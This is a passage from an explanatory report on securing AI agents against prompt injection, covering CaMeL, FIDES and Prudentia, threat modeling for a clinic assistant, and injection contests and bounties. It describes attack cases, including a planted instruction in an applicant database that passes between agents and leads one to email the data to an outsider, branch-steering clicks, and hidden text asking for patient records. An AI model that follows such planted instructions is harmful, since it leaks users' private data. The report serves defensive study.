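CaMeL guarantees that text from strangers can't add an action to the plan or, with suitable policies, supply a forbidden value. It doesn't guarantee that a summary is accurate or that the planner interpreted the request correctly.

The loss of usefulness was larger in later tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on professional tasks shared by a team of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate of all five models tested, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, which could have blocked more tasks. Part of the difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists, so developers must document the format of every tool's results.

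Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the guarantee. They built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the team to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept the planted text away from their planners. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

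The remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have software block any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests of five models with 949 attacks each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of the CaMeL defense, and none with separate channels. Using separate channels reduced usefulness in the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defense, so this test can't show how much CaMeL adds for a model that strong. The argument for guaranteed protection is that it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

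Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance. Their planner has to anticipate windows and pop-ups it will never see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. Their design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models and remained open to an attack they call branch steering. If an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice, the reading model may report a real one, and the plan's legitimate step for dismissing cookie notices then clicks on the advertisement. A policy is hard to write here because a click has no fixed effect and might close a window or make a purchase.

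### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built FIDES around labels that record the source and permitted readers of every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, into a new one, *z*, software works out the new labels:

- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
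- Readers(*z*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*), meaning the people who may read both.

If Ann and Tom may read the bakery's rota, but only Ann may read an email about wages, a message based on both documents can go to Ann but not to Tom.

Before each tool call, the software can run two checks. The first allows an action with consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. A developer can require either check or both.

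Once a model has read one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is also labeled untrusted, and it can no longer pay a bill. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables. The planner can pass a variable along unopened, have a quarantined model process it, or ask that model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A developer may decide to trust the answer, because a single yes or no cannot contain instructions. The planner can also open the variable, but then it can no longer take consequential actions.

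With FIDES's checks on, no attack in AgentDojo got past its policies. The labeling favored this result, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. In a real product, a developer has to guess where attacks will come from, and a wrong label removes the protection. FIDES also allows attacks that only change text, such as an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something from their order. The design also relies on the user and the tool descriptions being honest, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks or malicious tools.

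The checks made the agent considerably less useful. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

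FIDES lost 16 points on office tasks and about 46 on banking and messaging. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the task was to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works. Others were mistakes, such as confusing one variable with another. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

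### How often a person has to step in

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to secure designs. A secured agent that has to finish alone competes with an unsecured one that, in real products, would keep stopping to ask for approval. They therefore count the interruptions. If *v* is the number of times a person would have to step in during a task, their main measure is

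TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*.

TCR is the task completion rate. At *k* = 0 the agent gets no help, and with unlimited *k* it can ask any number of times. Another measure is the total number of interruptions across all completed tasks.

The agent Prudentia uses the same labels and checks as FIDES but gives its planner the security rules along with the tool descriptions. FIDES's planner doesn't receive the rules and encounters them by breaking them. Prudentia's planner also tracks whether it has read anything untrusted, and before it opens a variable, it must write down why it needs to and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means vouching for it so that it counts as trusted. If an agent opens an email that lists ten tasks, it needs ten approvals from the user, but asking the user to endorse the email first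 reduces that to one.

The results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks were the best of the four models tested.

| Agent | Completed without asking | Completed with unlimited asking | Interruptions in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

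Prudentia interrupted the user about once for every eleven tasks it completed, while the ordinary agent interrupted about three times for every four tasks. Without asking the user anything, Prudentia completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals, so the loss of usefulness had practically disappeared on this benchmark.

This depends on a capable planner. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia interrupted people three times as often as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may well do better. Prudentia also used far more computation. With GPT-4o, its model fees were roughly four to ten times those of the ordinary agent with labels, though they stayed below seven cents a task. The researchers had not yet tried to reduce these fees.

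In a second test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human help. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to know what strangers wrote on the page.

The larger uncertainty is how people would respond, because the study had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues instead assumed that a user would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. Less frequent approval prompts should reduce fatigue, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue is probably only part of the problem.

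Endorsement also makes each answer more consequential. An approval prompt can show the baker one payment, with its amount and payee. When she endorses an email, she vouches for all of it, including any text she overlooks, and the actions that follow need no further approval. Endorsement is safer if she would read the email carefully once but click through ten separate prompts, and more dangerous if she would skim the email but notice a strange payment. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of endorsement prompts to future work, and suggest that the prompts show where the data came from. They chose not to offer an equivalent shortcut for releasing private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

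### An inbox and one reply

Suppose the baker asks her agent each morning to summarize 20 new emails and answer one of them. Today the one to answer is from Rosa, who has a question about Saturday's cake. Another is from a fraudster and contains instructions to forward the bakery's bank statements.

If the agent asks before every action, the baker gets 23 prompts to approve opening the inbox, opening each email, looking up Rosa's order and sending the reply. The fraudster's instructions add a couple more, and she has to notice that they are different. If the attack changes the reply instead, she may have no chance to notice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can make an agent hide private data in an email as characters that don't appear on screen.

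With fixed minimal access, the agent can read the new emails and the order book, and can send only one message, to Rosa. It can't open the bank statements or write to the fraudster. However, the same model still reads all the new emails and the order book, so the fraudster's email could make it put another customer's details in the reply to Rosa.

With source labels, a quarantined model writes the summary, which only the baker sees. A separate model call drafts the reply from Rosa's email and her order. Rosa is allowed to read both, so the software sends the reply without asking the baker. If she asks about nuts in the flour and the answer is in a supplier's email, which she isn't allowed to read, the software asks the baker before sending the reply.

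The table covers 100 such mornings, all hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. In this example, the reply needs information from outside the usual sources on ten mornings, and the planner in the labeled design mishandles five tasks.

| Design | Prompts | Harm the fraudster's email could do | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 2,300 | A false summary, and anything the agent can do if she approves it | 0 |
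| Fixed minimal access | 0 | A false summary, and another customer's details in the reply | 10 |
| Source labels, with both checks | 10 | A false summary | 5 |

An agent that asked only before sending, changing or deleting something would prompt the user about 100 times instead of 2,300, which is why many products work that way. Which of the other two designs is better depends on how varied the work is. Minimal access suits a routine job, but if 40 mornings in 100 were unusual, it would fail on all 40.

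None of the designs prevents a false summary, and a false summary may be all a thief needs. If the baker reads in a summary that her plumber has a new account number, she may make the payment herself. Because labels record where each piece of text came from, the software can at least show "from a sender you have never written to" beside the claim.

### Who writes the rules

Systems that use source labels rarely need to prompt the user because someone has already decided which data to distrust, which actions matter and who may read what. In CaMeL and FIDES, the developer makes these decisions, and the same rules apply to every user. Michael and Roesner give the example of an agent that sends passport details only to recognized airlines. This rule suits most people, but it blocks someone who books through a small specialist agency and is too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport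 number.

Users could write their own rules in plain language. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that appear only in a model's instructions "Pretty Please" requests, and recommends enforcing rules in ordinary software wherever they are precise enough. That requires translating the user's sentence into something a program can check.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes how to convert a written policy for a car's voice assistant into executable rules. Under one rule, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. A language model first splits the policy into single rules and links each to the tools that trigger it. It then converts the window rule into steps that a program can follow. When the assistant calls the air-conditioning tool, the program fetches the position of every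 window, compares each with 20, and requires a call to close each window with a larger number. The program can apply the rule without interpreting any language.

The translation can go wrong. According to *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a model may turn the same sentence into different rules on different runs, even when each is valid code. *NOMOS* (2026) reports in its overview of the field that some developers also have a model write test cases, and regenerate the code until it passes them. This catches slips, but a model that has misread the rule may repeat the misreading in its tests. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a check that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule, and an analysis that looks for contradictions and for surprising conditions under which the rules allow an action.

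Sometimes the user's instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the baker writes, "Only pay suppliers I've paid before." A program could reasonably check whether the supplier's name appears in her records, or whether the account number does. Checking only the name would let the newsletter fraud through, because the plumber's name is in her records and only the account is new.

A user is unlikely to spot an error in a rule written as code, but she might spot it in an example, such as "Your plumber sends a new account number. Should I pay it without asking?" Such examples would let users correct a rule without learning the language it is written in, though they only help if somebody thinks of a case that exposes the error.

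Other rules concern a whole task instead of one action. A security team might require its agent to resolve or escalate every open incident before it finishes. CaMeL's policies can't easily express this because they are Python functions that examine one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates such requirements into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. It then checks every path through the agent's plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. This avoids prompting the user halfway through the task, but the method simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

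### Defaults for developers

Most users will never write a rule, so their protection depends on developers, who are often in a hurry too. Manuel Egele and colleagues (2013) examined 11,748 Android apps that used cryptographic tools and found at least one mistake in 88% of them. One common mistake was accepting a weak encryption mode that a standard Java library used by default when the programmer didn't name one.

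Software for building agents could make the safe choice the default. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. An agent built this way would treat a new tool as consequential, and the tool's output as untrusted, until a developer declares otherwise. A model that reads outside content would start with no tools. Messages between agents would have separate fields for instructions and data by default.

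Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend building agents for particular applications, with clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and combining several designs. They want every agent to run its actions in an isolated environment as far as possible. These are sound engineering habits, but somebody still has to judge which actions are consequential. For example, if an email agent can write to colleagues without approval, an attacker could use it to ask one of them to ignore a security alert, even though such messages may seem safe because they stay inside the company.

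### Losing people to less safe tools

People who can't get their work done with a strict agent may switch to one with fewer checks, or turn the checks off, as some users of Claude Code do. Either way, they lose the protection those checks provided. Wang and colleagues found that some prompt injection defenses made the agent refuse so early that it became unusable for complex tasks.

The objection has force, but how much depends on numbers. Suppose a strict design stops a certain attack completely, but a share *s* of its users leave for an unprotected agent, where the attack succeeds at rate *r*. A looser design keeps everyone and lets the attack succeed at rate *m*. If everybody faces the same number of attacks, the strict design leads to less harm overall when

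*s* × *r* < *m*.

With an illustrative *r* of 5% and *m* of 0.5%, the strict design is better if fewer than one user in ten leaves. As models become harder to hijack, *r* and *m* both fall, and the comparison depends on their ratio.

The evidence on *s* is indirect. Netskope's figures on personal accounts at work give only a hint, and they don't concern strict agents. The measured losses vary too much for a single verdict on strict designs. An agent that loses nearly half its messaging tasks, as FIDES did with GPT-4o, would probably drive many users away. Prudentia with GPT-5 would give them little reason to leave, unless they minded the cost or the wait. The objection is still strong for agents that work through the screen.

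How an agent responds to a failed check also matters a lot. In AgentDojo, Prudentia completed another 7% of tasks when it could ask for help instead of giving up. If the baker's agent refuses to deal with the landlord's email, she may paste it into another chatbot that has no checks. She has a reason to keep using the agent if it instead shows her the three things the landlord wants and asks which of them to do.

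## Finding threats with users and domain experts

CaMeL and FIDES can block a dangerous action only if somebody has written the right rule or labeled the data correctly. A rule that holds payments to new account numbers protects the baker because its author knew how invoice fraud works. Security engineers know many attacks, but few have worked in a bakery or a clinic. In participatory threat modeling, people who know the setting help write the threat model.

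Published methods for finding threats in language systems are mostly written for technical staff. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposal for automating part of this work with a language model, names security experts, developers and architects as examples of the people involved. It also notes that nobody had validated such methods empirically in industry. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three techniques on one system and found that they differed substantially in detail and focus, so the choice of method also matters.

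### The process in a clinic

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to answer messages that patients send by text or through its online patient portal. The assistant can look up records, book appointments and send replies.

The team first observes the work. A designer sits at the front desk and beside the nurse who answers messages, and notes what people do, including shortcuts missing from the official procedure. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that used a quicker method. Each group asked a clinician to describe their normal work, then looked for tasks in which a model might help. But when people describe their work, they tend to leave out things they do without thinking.

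The team and the participants then list what they must protect. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) builds a seven-step method around such a list. An engineer might list databases and passwords, while a patient might list the fact that she visits the clinic. The professionals whom Hu and colleagues interviewed had in effect started such a list when they decided which names and facts to delete before using a chatbot.

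The group writes misuse cases from the list. These are short stories about someone using a feature to do harm. Microsoft's guide for product designers, *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker*, offers starting questions. One is whether a feature is "confirming the presence, absence, or status of a user". If the clinic's assistant replies that it can't discuss Anna Reed's appointment, the sender learns that Anna is a patient. In one of the guide's own examples, an assistant rightly refuses to show secret keys but explains which roles can view them and who owns the project, so an attacker learns whom to target.

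Next, experts attack a prototype filled with invented patient records. The clinic's staff choose the goals of the attacks and judge how bad each result would be, and security testers work out how to reach those goals. The team fixes what it can and repeats all the attacks, including the ones that failed before, because a fix can create a new vulnerability. After release, staff and patients need a way to report problems that the testing missed.

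### What four people would add

The table imagines one threat from each of four people.

| Person | What they know | Threat | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Colleagues act on the dose in the latest message without rereading the thread | A forged note from a specialist doubles a dose | Ordinary software copies doses from the medication list, and a nurse approves any change |
| Receptionist | Former partners try to find out when a patient is due in | A stalker texts, "It's Anna, I have a new number. When is my appointment?" | Details go only to the number on file, and staff confirm a new number through the old one |
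| Patient, aged 16 | Her mother has her portal password | Her mother reads the assistant's replies about contraception | Parents get their own login, which does not open confidential topics |
| Security engineer | A model may follow instructions in an attachment | Hidden text in a document asks for other patients' records | The assistant can open only the sender's record, and the model that reads attachments has no tools |

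Prompt injection, the threat an engineer would raise, is well documented. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that it could cause serious privacy breaches in a poorly secured system with access to patient data. In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), one participant got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Nurses and receptionists would be unlikely to think of attacks that use hidden text in a document.

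But the engineer's restriction doesn't protect the 16-year-old when her mother logs in as her. The assistant opens only the sender's record, as designed, but it treats the daughter as the sender. Such logins are common. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* covered 3,429 accounts at three institutions, and guardians had used more than half of the accounts that had sent messages.

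Adults share passwords too. According to *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults*, when relatives use the patient's login, it is unclear who is writing, whereas if they have their own login, the patient can withdraw their access later. But *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* describes registration processes so limited or onerous that sharing a password may be easier. An engineer who responded to the stalker by making registration stricter could lead more people to share passwords, making it even harder to know who is writing.

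*Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, based on interviews with 10 older, low-income patients, considers a step after login that asks who is writing. The paper recognizes that this might seem to approve of shared passwords, and suggests that when a relative answers honestly, the portal should encourage both the relative and the patient to set up a separate login. An abusive relative could still lie, but the question would help the assistant avoid addressing a daughter as if she were her father.

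A nurse might also worry about losing a human check. In *An Untapped Potential in Primary Care*, physicians described talking to patients and caregivers separately and watching for signs of abuse, and they feared losing these checks online. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of replies drafted by language models. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. An assistant that sends its own replies removes the step where a nurse might catch a forged dose.

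### Errors found by domain experts

Most studies in which domain experts tested language systems looked for mistakes, with no attacker involved. Haduong, Gao and Smith (2024), in *Risks and NLP Design*, argue that designers can assess risks properly only for a particular use and its likely users. Their six-part questionnaire asks:

1. who the users are, and what could hurt them
2. which errors are common, and what harm each could do
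3. how vague or confident an answer should be
4. when the system should decline to answer
5. how it should combine conflicting answers
6. how users might misread a response

They tried it on a system that answers questions about recipes. They filled in the questionnaire once, had three culinary experts and eight paid online workers judge the system's answers to 60 questions, and then revised their questionnaire responses. They had expected people to dislike hedged answers, but 79% of the answers with the top satisfaction rating contained hedging. They had also been wary of answers that recommended particular brands, but people liked them.

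The model in that study, GPT-3, is long obsolete, but designers can use the questions with any model. The questionnaire has no question about attackers, however. GPT-3 sometimes recommended recipe pages that did not exist. This is a nuisance for a cook, but an attacker could register one of the invented addresses and put malware there. Adding the question "Who would gain if this answer were wrong?" would help a team notice such cases.

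At the clinicians' workshop, 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background, worked in 12 groups for about two hours. They found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one case, a participant uploaded the same spine image twice, labeled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. Another answer favored a knee replacement for a woman whose symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa. A programmer could have caught the first error but probably not the second. The organizers told participants to assume that users meant well, so the workshop was not designed to find security flaws. It also recorded only failures, so it can't provide an error rate.

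*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT by 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. Medically trained reviewers judged 303 of 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. Participants were trying to provoke failures, so this isn't an everyday error rate. The privacy results are the most useful for a threat model. Only 31 responses had privacy problems, but 15 of these were among the 280 responses about communicating with patients, a rate of 5.4% compared with 1.3% for all other tasks.

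In one case, a psychiatrist phoned a patient and reached the patient's assistant. The psychiatrist asked ChatGPT what to say to the assistant, and it wrote a script that mentioned the patient's depression. A tester looking for unauthorized access would have found nothing wrong, since the psychiatrist was entitled to the information. The problem was that the script disclosed it to the assistant, which a clinician would quickly notice.

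In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) had five clinicians rank 12 scenarios by the harm that bad advice could do. The researchers then altered patients' messages in simulated chats with three small commercial models. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 chats (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without the attack. A follow-up with larger models assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser rewrote outgoing messages. An attacker with that much control could often alter the answers on the screen too, so the result is weak evidence about the risk from hidden text in a document. The clinicians' ranking is still useful to a security team, which could not easily have identified deadly advice on its own.

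### Public contests

Contests recruit many attackers and pay for success. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorized message. The 2025 agent competition covered jailbreaks as well as indirect injection, and offered $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later contest, in which attackers also had to hide what they had done from the user.

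| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMail-Inject*, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | About 3,000 | 0.8% |
| 2025 agent competition | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | More than 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The shares are not comparable. Participants in *LLMail-Inject* had to get past added defenses and couldn't see the assistant's answer. Those in the third contest saw the whole conversation before they attacked, which is more than most real attackers would know.

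Contests can expose weaknesses that standard tests miss. Abdelnabi and colleagues used emails from their contest to test a Meta model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. In earlier benchmarks, which reuse a few templates, less than 5% of attacks on this model had succeeded, but 32% of the contest emails worked. Many of them read like ordinary office mail.

A large crowd seems to help mainly because it is more likely to include a few very good attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The most successful family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the five families each came from a single person.

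The organizers chose the goals in all three contests, so the results measure how hard it is to reach a known goal. No participant had to discover that a stalker might want an appointment time. A clinic would get more from a contest that used the clinic's own misuse cases as goals.

### Experts, lay people and automated attackers

No study seems to have had domain experts, lay people and automated attackers all attack the same system. There are partial comparisons.

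*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared contest participants with an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, several hundred people may have tried each scenario, and the search had only one run of up to 800 attempts. It is fairer to compare the search with the three individuals who tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

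*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed data from 1,674 people who attempted 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. But only 5.2% of the users automated their attacks, and they may have been better attackers to begin with. On some creative challenges, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who used automation.

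Both studies date from 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since. Automated attackers can also build on human work. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful contest emails into 12 families and write 500 new attacks from them. Without revision, 90 of the new attacks worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

People may keep an advantage in judging results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) acknowledges that, for some goals, judging whether a violation is harmful takes specialized expertise. In the recipe study by Haduong and colleagues, the online workers gave the top satisfaction rating to 94.4% of GPT-3's answers, while the culinary experts gave it to 53.8%. The evidence is limited because there were only three experts and they often disagreed, but such a wide gap suggests that lay judges overlook faults.

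It makes sense for domain experts to choose the attack goals and judge the damage, while software tries thousands of ways to achieve them. Experts are more useful for this planning than for noticing attacks during their ordinary work.

### Whether participation reduces successful attacks

No study appears to have compared incidents or attack success for language systems designed with and without users and domain experts. If these people find more threats, it seems reasonable to expect a safer system. A good test would give several teams the same budget to build the same assistant, randomly assign half of them to work with users and domain experts, and have independent attackers test every assistant.

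Some of the closest evidence comes from ordinary computer security. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Rock Stevens and colleagues taught a threat-modeling method to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computers. Thirty days later, 20 of them were using it regularly. After 120 days, defenses they had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts. The study had no comparison group, so other defenses might have stopped some of these attacks anyway. The participants were also security staff, whose knowledge differs from that of experts in other fields, such as nurses.

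After the first phase of *LLMail-Inject*, the organizers used what they had learned from the attacks to strengthen the defenses. In the second phase, nobody beat all the defenses combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, but the organizers had changed several things at once and there were only about a quarter as many attempts. Participants supplied attacks but had no say in the design, so this is tentative evidence for testing and fixing more than for participation.

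*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* reports another experiment, in which a guiding tool helped different types of users reproduce a threat model made by cybersecurity experts. This is encouraging for teams without a security expert. But the case for involving a receptionist depends on threats missing from the experts' model, which the experiment could not detect.

There is fairly good evidence that domain experts find errors other people would miss. They plausibly also find attacks others would miss, especially ones that depend on how a clinic or a bakery works. Finding a threat prevents harm only if the team fixes it, and nobody has measured how much harm this prevents.

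### Objections to participation

Critics argue that participation is often for show. Spencer (2024), in *Human-Centric NLP or AI-Centric Illusion?*, contends that much language technology called human-centric uses people as data or benchmarks instead of involving them. One of Spencer's three cases is a study that used people's eye movements to improve image captions but did not discuss any real-world use. Three chosen cases can't show how common the problem is, but it can clearly occur in threat modeling too. A company could hold a workshop with nurses and then ship the product unchanged. To prevent this, the team can record every threat that participants raise, note what was changed in response or why nothing was, and show participants the record.

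Participants are also rarely representative. The workshop run by Balazadeh and colleagues lacked many clinical specialties. This limits what a team can conclude. A single patient can establish that parents use their children's passwords, but no small group can establish that a list of threats is complete. If one patient in ten would think of a certain threat, ten patients picked at random have about a 65% chance of including someone who does. If only one in a hundred would, the chance is about 10%. A team with ten places should therefore look for people with unusual reasons to fear a leak, such as a patient who has left a violent partner, rather than pick participants at random.

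Expert time is expensive, which limits the number and diversity of tests (*Building Safe GenAI Applications*, 2025). The clinicians' workshop took about 92 person-hours to find 32 prompts, or nearly three hours each, not counting preparation. The 2025 agent competition paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack, excluding the organizers' time and the cost of running the models, but many of the attacks were probably similar. A small clinic can't afford either exercise for every product it buys, but the company that sells the assistant to hundreds of clinics can. Each clinic could then spend an afternoon checking the threat model against its own routines.

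Ziems and colleagues note that people who test models for harmful behavior are often exposed to disturbing material for long periods, which raises serious concerns about their mental health. In 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya who labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour. Fair pay, short sessions and the right to stop without giving a reason would help, and software can review the most repetitive material. Participatory design can also threaten participants' privacy. The 16-year-old shouldn't have to reveal her own situation to people who work at her clinic. Misuse cases about invented patients let her explain what could go wrong without saying whether it has happened to her.

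Attackers adapt, so any list of threats goes out of date. In *LLMail-Inject*, one text classifier caught 60.4% of the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, but only 42.5% of those from the second phase. A language model instructed to look for injections caught 99.4% and then 96.5%. A rule that sends appointment details only to the number on file stays effective longer than any filter, because it doesn't depend on a stalker's wording. Domain experts are well placed to suggest such rules because they know which of the attackers' goals stay the same.

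### Reports and bounties after release

Some threats show up only when thousands of people use a system. Telegram users reportedly discussed the weakness behind the Instagram takeovers for weeks before Meta found it.

A reporting channel for patients and staff can be a button beside every reply, with no proof required. A receptionist's vague complaint that "it told someone too much" may be the first sign of an attack. Reports should go to a person and, like warnings, pass through software that the assistant can't control.

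Outside researchers need a more formal way to report flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would follow agreed rules and describe flaws on a standard form, so that developers could reproduce and sort them more easily. Developers would run disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The proposals cover safety problems as well as security flaws, so they would also apply to the clinicians' findings.

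Contest results support the proposal to share reports. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model tested by Dziemian and colleagues, worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A company that fixes such a flaw quietly may leave its competitors' users exposed. But wide sharing also makes criminals more likely to get a working attack before everyone has fixed the flaw. Contest organizers have handled this risk in different ways. Abdelnabi and colleagues published their whole collection. Dziemian's team gave each developer the attacks on its own models, gave the full set to the British and American governments' testing institutes, and published only 95 attacks that had not worked on any closed model.

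A bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. When OpenAI opened its bounty program in April 2023, it excluded problems with what its models said, so jailbreaks earned nothing. Sponsors now pay for attacks on the models themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several leading labs, for indirect prompt injection against agents already in use. Gray Swan, which hosts that bounty, also held new rounds of its injection contest through August 2026.

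Bounties attract skilled attackers, but also people who submit anything that might pay. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. Bounties also tend to reward flaws that the finder can reproduce on demand, which suits a security researcher better than a nurse who saw a wrong dose once on a busy shift. A clinic's supplier therefore needs the simple button as well as the bounty.

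The supplier should turn each confirmed report into a misuse case and retest every case whenever it changes the model. An upgrade can bring back old problems or introduce new ones. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, 81 of the 376 prompts got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer version.
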